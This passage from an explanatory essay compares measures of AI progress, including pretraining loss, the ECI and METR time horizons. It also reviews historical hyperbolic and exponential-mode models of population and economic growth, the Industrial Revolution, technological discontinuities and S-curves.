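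Pachocki argues that most other AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from this prediction training. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. That change looks modest, which is a good reason not to judge the importance of a drop in loss by its size. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI now predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear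 at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki also wanted companies to adopt common limits on loss, and to stay within each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models by rewarding good results. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples:

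| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but scores well below o3, a reasoning model. (Anthropic's index uses mostly internal benchmarks, and the online notes *Epoch AI* caution against comparing its scores with Epoch's.)

Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that they would shift their effort to reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the post as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path". Because each company tests on its own code, outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels.

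Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much AI progress a model's loss fails to capture, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading private models, but it suggests that perplexity leaves out too much to measure AI progress as a whole.

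Ord worried that OpenAI's curve might partly reflect a growing emphasis on code in training. Ivanov found that perplexity on code, web text and other material gave much the same result in the open models, so this is probably not a large problem, at least for those models.

The choice between these measures can move an elbow by almost two years. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) places the chart's elbow in February 2026. On the ECI, the elbow comes in April 2024. Both dates could be right if reasoning models caused the earlier speed-up and better pretraining caused the later one.

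### Matching the measure to the question

Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking all three makes sense for a company managing risk, but someone looking for an elbow needs to pick one measure for each question, because a set of measures can give several dates for it.

| Question | Measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
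| Is performance across benchmarks rising faster? | ECI, in points per year | Whether the mix of benchmarks changed at the same time |
| Can AI do longer software tasks? | METR's time horizon | Whether the estimate is below 16 hours |
| Is pretraining improving faster? | Loss on one fixed text, within one company | Whether the tokens or the training mix changed |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Time needed to reach a stated research result | How long it would have taken without AI |
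| Is AI changing the economy? | Output, employment and spending | Delays and other causes |

It also helps to choose the measure and the scale before looking at the data, because someone who picks among these indices and their logarithms afterwards can probably find a bend at whatever date they want.

Stating a speed-up in units of time avoids part of the scale problem. Three years of advances in four months is nine times the old rate on every scale, because the starting and finishing levels are the same. At the frontier, however, no model has reached the new level before, so someone has to estimate how long the old trend would have taken to get there. Suppose time horizons were one, two and four hours at six-month intervals, and six months later the best model reaches 16 hours. If the old trend was exponential, it would have taken a year to reach 16 hours, so progress is twice as fast. If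 the latest gain of two hours per half-year is extended in a straight line, it would have taken three years, so progress is six times as fast.

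## Fitting curves to population and economic history

AI benchmarks go back only a few years, so people who want a long record of accelerating growth use world population and economic output. Researchers have fitted curves to these since 1960. Most of the curves have a finite-time singularity, meaning that they reach infinity at a specific date. In the most famous one, that date is Friday, November 13, 2026.

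### The 1960 hyperbola

That date comes from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual view of animal populations, in which crowding makes animals compete for food and so slows their growth. They suggested that people might be an exception. Because people can communicate, they can cooperate against nature, and a larger population may be better at it. If so, the growth rate should rise with the size of the population, N:

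growth rate = aN^(1/k)

Here a and k are positive constants. The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit had k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion, with the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. So the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the singularity. The formula has only three constants, yet its typical error over two thousand years of history was about 7%. They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have dated the singularity using the formula and the population figures of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

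The margin of 5.5 years describes how precisely the end date can be estimated from the data if growth stays on the curve. It does not account for the chance that growth leaves the curve, which von Foerster and colleagues hoped would happen. They wanted governments to find a way to keep families to just over two children.

### How the forecast failed

The formula predicted world population well for more than thirty years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the end date. But the growth rate had dropped below the formula's about twenty years earlier. The table compares the formula with rounded modern estimates.

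| Year | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual | Population, formula | Population, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 1975 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2019 | 12.6% | 1.1% | 23 billion | 7.8 billion |

By 1975 the population was more than 10% ahead of the curve, so it took another two decades to fall behind. Checking the forecast against the population would therefore have revealed the failure much later than checking it against the growth rate. In October 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* noted that the date was a month away and the population was still finite. When the date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive, whereas the formula had predicted around 200 billion by the start of that year.

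The main cause was a fall in births. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). The paper, by David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a later attempt to fit the same kind of curve.

This could not have been predicted from the fitted series. In the 1960s population was growing faster than the formula predicted, so if anything the newest data pointed to an earlier singularity. The figures for individual countries did contain a hint. French families had been getting smaller since around 1800, and population growth in the United States had slowed considerably since the 1820s. Such changes are hard to see in a world total while poorer countries are growing quickly. Someone with a theory of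 why richer people have fewer children might have expected the rest of the world to follow, but no one could have inferred that from the curve alone.

### Kremer's feedback loop

The fall in births interrupted a feedback loop that the economist Michael Kremer described in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Roodman explains that Kremer's model combines two older ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that when people produce more than they need to survive, they have more children until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. The second is that a larger population contains more inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use.

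Suppose output is Y = AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is less than 1 because land is limited. If income per person, Y/P, always returns to the same level, population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = ½, for example, doubling the level of technology quadruples the population. Suppose also that technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people. Population's percentage growth rate is then also proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola, almost exactly the one that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted.

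A small change to the model removes the end date. Kremer adapted his model from one by the economist Ronald Lee, in which each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of multiplying it. Lee's version produces double exponential growth. In both versions, people produce ideas and ideas support more people, so one can accept that loop without accepting a singularity.

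Kremer tested his model on population estimates going back a million years, checking whether the growth rate from one estimate to the next depended on the population at the start. In the series up to 1960, each doubling of population multiplied the growth rate by about 2.3. (The exponent was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11; steady exponential growth would give zero.) He adjusted the model for later years because, above some level of income, extra output no longer leads people to have more children. A commenter on Roodman's post *Modeling the Human Trajectory* didn't find this puzzling, since models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. That is reasonable, but it also means that a good fit to the past is weak evidence of how long the model will keep working.

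One way to keep the hyperbola is to fit it to economic output, which kept growing quickly after births fell. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted curves of this kind to long-run data, taking their output figures from the economist Brad De Long, whose estimates go back a million years. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, but did not expect infinite output. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes their view that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is a sensible way to interpret an infinity, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because an explosion, a collapse or a permanent slowdown would each count as a change of regime.

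### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, rather than as a single curve. He used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them De Long's. A sum of four exponentials missed these estimates by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed them by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because a sum of four has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has three.

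Hanson preferred a version with three modes. It combines two modes x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is an ordinary sum when a is 1. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
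| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold so far |

The switch to farming is sharp (a = 2.4), which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land. The switch to industry is extremely gradual (a = 0.094), because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. This gradual switch is why the model dates the dominance of industry to 2020, long after the first factories. The model therefore has bends, but the latest one takes several centuries.

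Hanson forecast the next bend by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Growth under hunting was about 150 times faster than the growth in the brains of the largest-brained animals over the previous 550 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode of growth. One way of counting doublings gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

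The closeness of the three doubling times is misleading. Three ratios are a tiny sample, and one of them concerns animal brains rather than output. With the sum of four exponentials, the same method gives anything from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had given a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of another version refers to days. The predicted date is no more certain. Hanson acknowledged that he was assuming there would be another mode at all, since the economy may be approaching fundamental limits.

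Hanson tested the method using only figures up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates. The results are encouraging, but the test was easy because industrial growth was well under way by 1900. A harder test would use only data from before the elbow, for example up to 1700, when there was little or no sign of an industrial mode.

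The preferred model has also fit the data less well since Hanson published it. Its constants imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled.

Hanson thought people might be able to find a new mode while it was still too small to affect the total. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He considered this only weak evidence that science drives the industrial mode. Journals are also much easier to pick out now than they would have been in 1750, when many other things were growing quickly too.

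### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman went back to a single law of growth, but added chance. In his model, the growth rate of world output, Y, has three parts:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

The constant s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ is a steady rate of loss. Like ε in the earlier model of technology, B measures how much the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so any B above 0 allows a singularity.

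The shocks matter because their effects build up. A plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that depends on it. Kremer's method does not capture this buildup because it treats the error in each period as a separate disturbance. Roodman compared the two methods on simulated histories for which he knew the true B, and the estimates from Kremer's method were almost three times as scattered.

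In Roodman's preferred fit, which covers 10,000 BC to 2019, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. The estimated probability that it never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, because shocks in the model have little effect once the economy is this large. That estimate doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong, and Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite.

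He also reported where the model fails. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 climbed higher within the range that the model predicted, but since 1960 it has sunk lower in that range with every observation. When he applied the model to income per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BC. Applied to population, the model put the median explosion in 2175, about 150 years later than von Foerster and colleagues had, partly because Roodman's data include the fall in births.

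The recent misses are the most damaging because they come from the best data. A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent and an end date of 2047 implies that the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the actual average since 2000 was 3.7%. To reach the singularity in 2047, growth would first have to jump to a rate that the world economy has never had.

### Why the same figures fit both models

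Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's sequence of growth modes describe much the same long-run pattern. The hyperbola is smooth and reaches infinity at a single date, while the sequence has an elbow at each change of mode and gives a rough date and size for the next. In Hanson's table, output grew about 480-fold during the hunting era, and the growth rate then rose about 250-fold. Output grew about 190-fold during the farming era, and the growth rate then rose about 140-fold. The growth rate therefore rose almost in proportion to output, as it does on a hyperbola, but in steps.

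The modes also get shorter. Hunting lasted about two million years and farming about seven thousand. If every later mode brought similar gains, the next would last only months, and the one after that perhaps a day. Roodman points out that Hanson's model therefore has a singularity too if the sequence never stops, because infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the sequence within a few decades.

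The models differ mainly in how growth behaves within each step. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises throughout the farming era, while in Hanson's model it stays steady for thousands of years and then turns upward. The table shows the annual growth in world output implied by the smooth hyperbola that ends in 2047 and by Hanson's preferred model.

| Year | Hyperbola | Hanson's sequence |
|---|---|---|
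| 3000 BC | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| AD 1 | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 1000 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| 1500 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 1700 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 2019 | 6.5% | 5.5% |

Between 3000 BC and AD 1000, the growth rate rises almost fivefold on the hyperbola but hardly changes in Hanson's model. Total growth over the period is still similar, about 17-fold on the hyperbola and 21-fold in Hanson's model. The gap is wider in the middle of the period. By 1000 BC, output has grown 2.5-fold on the hyperbola and 4.5-fold in Hanson's model, which differ by a factor of 1.8. To tell the two models apart, you would need to know ancient world output to well within a factor of two.

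### How good the ancient figures are

World population is known only roughly for most of history. In one research database that Roodman uses, the uncertainty is 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Published estimates usually agree more closely than this, but largely because researchers have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, and a series with dozens of entries contains far fewer independent measurements than entries.

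The figures for output are weaker still, since for most of history they are derived from population figures. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman multiplied population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. To fill the gaps between later estimates of average income, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling slightly during the fourteenth century, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

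Published estimates can contain mistakes. One of Hanson's two earliest figures is a population of half a million around 750,000 BC, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the area by the population density given in that paper and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed the paper was wrong.

In response to worries about the data, Roodman argues that the ancient figures have little effect on his end date. When he multiplied the oldest ones by about 2.7, adjusting later figures less and modern ones hardly at all, the median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2043. When he divided by the same factors, it moved to 2050. Switching to De Long's series made more difference, moving the date from 2031 to 2022 when both series were cut off in 2000.

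These checks show that errors in the ancient figures are unlikely to move the date by centuries. But every version assumes that growth follows a hyperbola, so the checks can't test that assumption or show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

### Garfinkel's doubts about smooth acceleration

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Ben Garfinkel, reviews the evidence for the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. In the comments on the post, Garfinkel reported a regression like Kremer's on population data up to 1700. The estimated exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Because that range includes zero, the data up to 1700 do not clearly rule out steady exponential growth.

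Paul Christiano, who had defended super-exponential growth in reply to Felten, thought this was the wrong test, because growth rates over short intervals are mostly noise. He preferred to compare long periods. If the world economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. The usual figures imply roughly fiftyfold growth, so growth must have sped up at some point.

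This is a strong argument that growth accelerated, but it depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. Christiano noted that if growth between AD 1 and 1500 was only twofold, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth for the earlier period. That is close enough to 50-fold that errors in the data could explain the difference. The argument also doesn't show whether the acceleration was smooth.

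Garfinkel leaned towards separate phases because foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to grow for different reasons. Farmers can accumulate tools and animals in a way that people on the move cannot. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, and organised research hardly existed. He thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below some maximum rate. He also cited radiocarbon evidence that farming set off separate accelerations in different regions, which would appear as one smooth curve in a world total. But he thought there was about a one in three chance that this evidence is useless for the question.

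Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change at once. Garfinkel answered that they seem to have changed within a few centuries, even if no one can explain why. He pointed to accounts in which one change sets off the next, such as high English wages encouraging labour-saving machines, which then ran on cheap coal. He considered the smooth and the phased accounts about equally plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is slightly more favourable to steady acceleration, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

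Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820. But he objected to Garfinkel's argument on two grounds. A singularity requires only that B is above 0, so evidence against exact proportionality (B = 1) does not rule one out. Episodic growth is also no reason to expect a calmer future, since Hanson's episodes lead to an even more sudden acceleration than the hyperbola does.

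Both objections are right, but neither addresses the decades since 1960, when growth did not accelerate, according to the best available data. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, attributes both the long acceleration and its end to changes in population growth. If new ideas get harder to find, steady economic growth needs a steadily growing population to supply researchers, and accelerating economic growth needs population growth to accelerate too. On this account, population growth accelerated while extra output led to extra people, and stopped accelerating when richer people began having fewer children.

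The loop could start again if there were another way to turn output into researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large new increase in growth. The historical series can't show whether AI will have that effect, because only people did research in the period they cover.

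## How past transitions looked to people living through them

Growth sped up with the switch to industry, the latest of Hanson's growth modes. The switch began in Britain, where the founders of modern economics were writing at the time, and they expected growth to stop.

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The historian E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that the Industrial Revolution was largely imperceptible to the people living through it. A British person in the 1790s knew that France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to hear that Britain was having a more important one. The economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo even dismissed the possibility of an industrial revolution.

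They argued that all production needs labour, capital and land, and that labour and capital can grow but the amount of land is fixed. Land supplied wool, leather and timber as well as food, and even iron depended on it, because smelters burned charcoal. As the economy grew, people would have to farm worse land or work the good land harder, so each extra worker would add less. Growth would slow and then end. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature would make this state permanent. Malthus argued, as Wrigley (2003) recounts, that unchecked population grows exponentially while the food supply grows linearly at best.

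This was a good theory, and it fitted every earlier boom. It failed because coal supplied energy without using up farmland or forest. Wrigley's figures in an essay for VoxEU imply that coal already provided half the energy used in England and Wales in the early 1700s, before Smith was born. Its share rose to 79% a century later and 92% by the 1850s.

These figures would not have shown an elbow even if someone had collected them at the time. Coal use per person doubled roughly every fifty years for three centuries, which is steady exponential growth. But its uses changed. Until the early eighteenth century coal supplied only heat, and muscles did most of the mechanical work. The steam engine slowly made it possible to use coal for mechanical work too. To see the transition coming, an observer needed a theory of why coal mattered, and the best theory available did not account for coal.

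Some effects were obvious to the workers who felt them. As power looms spread, the weekly wages of handloom weavers fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. But the collapse of one trade was no evidence that the whole economy would keep growing.

Karl Marx's generation was the first to see that output was rising quickly and would probably keep rising. Friedrich Engels wrote of an "industrial revolution" in 1845, and Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, made the phrase common in English.

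### How historians cut the growth rates

Historians had to reconstruct the growth of British output long afterwards, and the early estimates were much too high. The table shows four estimates for roughly 1800 to 1830. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

| Year of estimate | Output growth per year | TFP growth per year |
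|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 1985 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1992 | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 2019 | 1.62% | 0.19% |

The first three rows are from *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003), and the last is from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). In the 2019 estimate, capital grew by 1.59% a year and hours worked by 1.33%. With a weight of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on labour, these account for 1.43 points of the 1.62% growth in output, leaving 0.19 points for productivity. Over thirty years, the 1981 estimate implies that productivity rose by 47%, and the 2019 estimate implies 6%.

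The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley made most of the early cuts to the growth estimates. Crafts found that the older figures used an unsuitable price index to adjust incomes for inflation. Harley found that the standard index of industrial production gave too much weight to cotton, whose output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815. If cotton started with 6% of industrial output and all other industries doubled over those 45 years, total output would grow by about 2.7% a year. An index that wrongly gave cotton 12% would show growth of 3.4%. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley (1982) concluded that industry had grown about a third more slowly than people believed, so its output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as they had thought.

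The economist Peter Temin objected that if productivity had advanced in only a few industries, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, but it exported them. Crafts and Harley replied with a model that reconciles these exports with narrow productivity growth, though Antràs and Voth note that it has some puzzling implications. Antràs and Voth ran their own test, based on the fact that a more productive economy must pay more to workers, landowners or the owners of capital. They tracked these payments from 1770 to 1860 and also found slow productivity growth. This is fairly strong support for the lower figures, because it comes from different records.

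Better statistics would have been of limited help to people at the time. In Crafts's figures, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.15% a year from 1700 to 1760 and by 0.19% from 1800 to 1830, a difference nobody could have detected. Its growth reached 0.46% a year in the next quarter-century and 1.34% between 1856 and 1873. Steam power contributed only about 0.014 percentage points to annual TFP growth before 1830, because so little of the economy used it. Growth in total output did speed up in the 1780s, but mainly because labour and capital grew faster, so a follower of Malthus could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary boom.

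Even now, the date of the break depends on the series and the method. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fits trends with breaks to output from 1270 to 1913. Growth in total output rises from 0.60% to 2.04% a year in 1781. Growth in output per person rises in 1663, falls in 1707, and rises again in 1822, from 0.27% to 1.03%. Ricardo's book therefore came 36 years after the break in total output but five years before the 1822 break in output per person. Another team, which allowed only two breaks and used data up to 2011, put them in 1582 and 1853.

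Crafts and Mills also tried a smoothing method that does not assume sharp breaks. Its margins of error were so wide that no change in trend growth was statistically significant, even though the data cover six centuries and include the Industrial Revolution. They prefer the model with breaks, which has much narrower margins. But those margins are calculated as if the break dates were known. Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, starting from an earlier historical account, and then checked nearby alternatives.

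A newer estimate of when growth sped up has also changed between versions. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) finds that productivity growth in England began in 1600. The abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted in 2021 dated the acceleration to 1810, a 2023 draft dated it to about 1770, and the latest figures show growth of 2% per decade up to 1800 and 5% from 1810.

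### Electricity, computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a mismatch that became known as the productivity paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, and replied that electricity had gone through the same phase.

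An observer in 1990 was about as far from the start of the computer age as an observer in 1900 was from the start of the electrical age. The light bulb dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881, while Intel's memory chip dates from 1969 and the microprocessor from about 1970. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting by 1900, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's argument, puts the factory share at half by about 1920, when the productivity gains began.

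Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that the large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts to carry power from a central engine, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

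David's comparison explains how a useful technology can have no visible effect on productivity for decades. It is less helpful for telling a useful technology from a useless one, because both look the same in the statistics until the gains arrive. It also doesn't reliably predict when they will arrive. A forty-year lag would put the gains from computers around 2010, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later. In Britain, output per hour grew by 0.07% a year between 2007 and 2016.

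Crafts cites figures showing that American TFP growth rose from 0.4% a year in 1855–1890 to 1.3% in 1890–1905, and then only to 1.5% in 1905–1927. Most of the acceleration came before electricity powered many factories, so something else must have caused much of it.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

Some transitions are obvious immediately. When the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic began working in 1858, people celebrated in the streets. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched for sudden jumps like this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020).

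AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year, stands at 600, and reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls a jump "large" if it is 100 years or more. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgement.

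The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps across 20 of the trends. These came from 63 events, only ten of which produced a jump both large and robust. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but that share overstates how common such jumps are, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports 12 big jumps among 50 technologies, with a guess that about four of the 50, or 8%, would prove large and robust.

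*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes what came before the ten events, including the first nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were over 2,000 times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives. Physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing the weapons. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material.

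Thresholds also explain two of the jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when a plane could cover the distance, planes were about four times as fast as liners, so the record jumped even though planes had improved steadily for years. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to get across an ocean. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds catch up with plane speeds could have predicted this jump. Doing so would have required watching a trend that did not yet affect the record and knowing where the threshold was.

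The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On an exponential trend, it was some 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. The printing press cut the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43, which is a change in slope rather than a jump. Chess programs and image recognition, the two AI trends in the study, had no jump of more than ten years.

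Grace also noticed that 15 trends changed growth rate sharply, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds generally, a jump is a warning of faster growth. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from the method. If progress speeds up from two units a year to 20 and the next measurement comes five years later, the calculation gives a jump of 45 years even though only the slope changed.

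A technology can jump on one measure without changing much in practice. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) finds that the first version of a technology is almost always of little practical use and that rapid improvement follows. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. At that rate, a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

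### Which delays apply to AI

Slow statistics hardly hinder the measurement of what AI models can do, because testers can publish benchmark scores within days of a release. A jump as large as the missile's would be reported the same week. Figures on economic output and productivity take longer to arrive, and statisticians revise them for years.

Measures of AI progress are also subject to revision, because an index of many benchmarks depends on how they are weighted, as the old index of British industry did. But AI researchers can often run a new test on an old model, while historians can't go back and count the cloth woven in 1770.

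Ricardo's theory ruled out lasting growth, so he had no reason to treat a boom as the start of it. People who work on AI have had a theory of runaway growth since Good's paper, and some of them expect to see it soon. They are less likely to overlook an explosion than Ricardo was, but more likely to mistake a temporary speed-up for one.

Rapid growth in a small sector barely shows in aggregate statistics. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy raises its productivity by 10% a year, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to overall growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair and soothing toddlers. It cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that most of the conditions for an economic singularity are far from met.

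Firms will probably be slow to deploy AI, as they were with electricity, because they have to reorganise their work before they gain much. But Good's feedback loop could begin inside a few AI companies that reorganise their own research, while their share of national output is still small. Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is not speeding up AI research, although they are good evidence that it has not yet transformed the economy.

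## Telling an explosion from the first half of an S-curve

The first half of an S-curve is one kind of temporary speed-up that people could mistake for an explosion. The two are hard to tell apart early on because the start of an S-curve is almost exponential and contains very little information about where the curve will level off.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at level y is r(1 − y/K). If r is 40% a year, growth has slowed only to 38% by the time the curve reaches 5% of its ceiling. Yearly measurements that are typically off by 10% can't show such a small change.

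In the table, all three curves start at 1. The values of r are 0.400 for the lower ceiling, 0.390 for the higher one, and 0.389 for the exponential.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 10 | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
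| 15 | 80.3 | 258 | 342 |
| 20 | 96.8 | 710 | 2,392 |

The three curves stay within about 1% of one another for the first five years, although one has no ceiling and the other two have ceilings that differ by a factor of ten. By year 20, the two curves with ceilings differ by a factor of seven.

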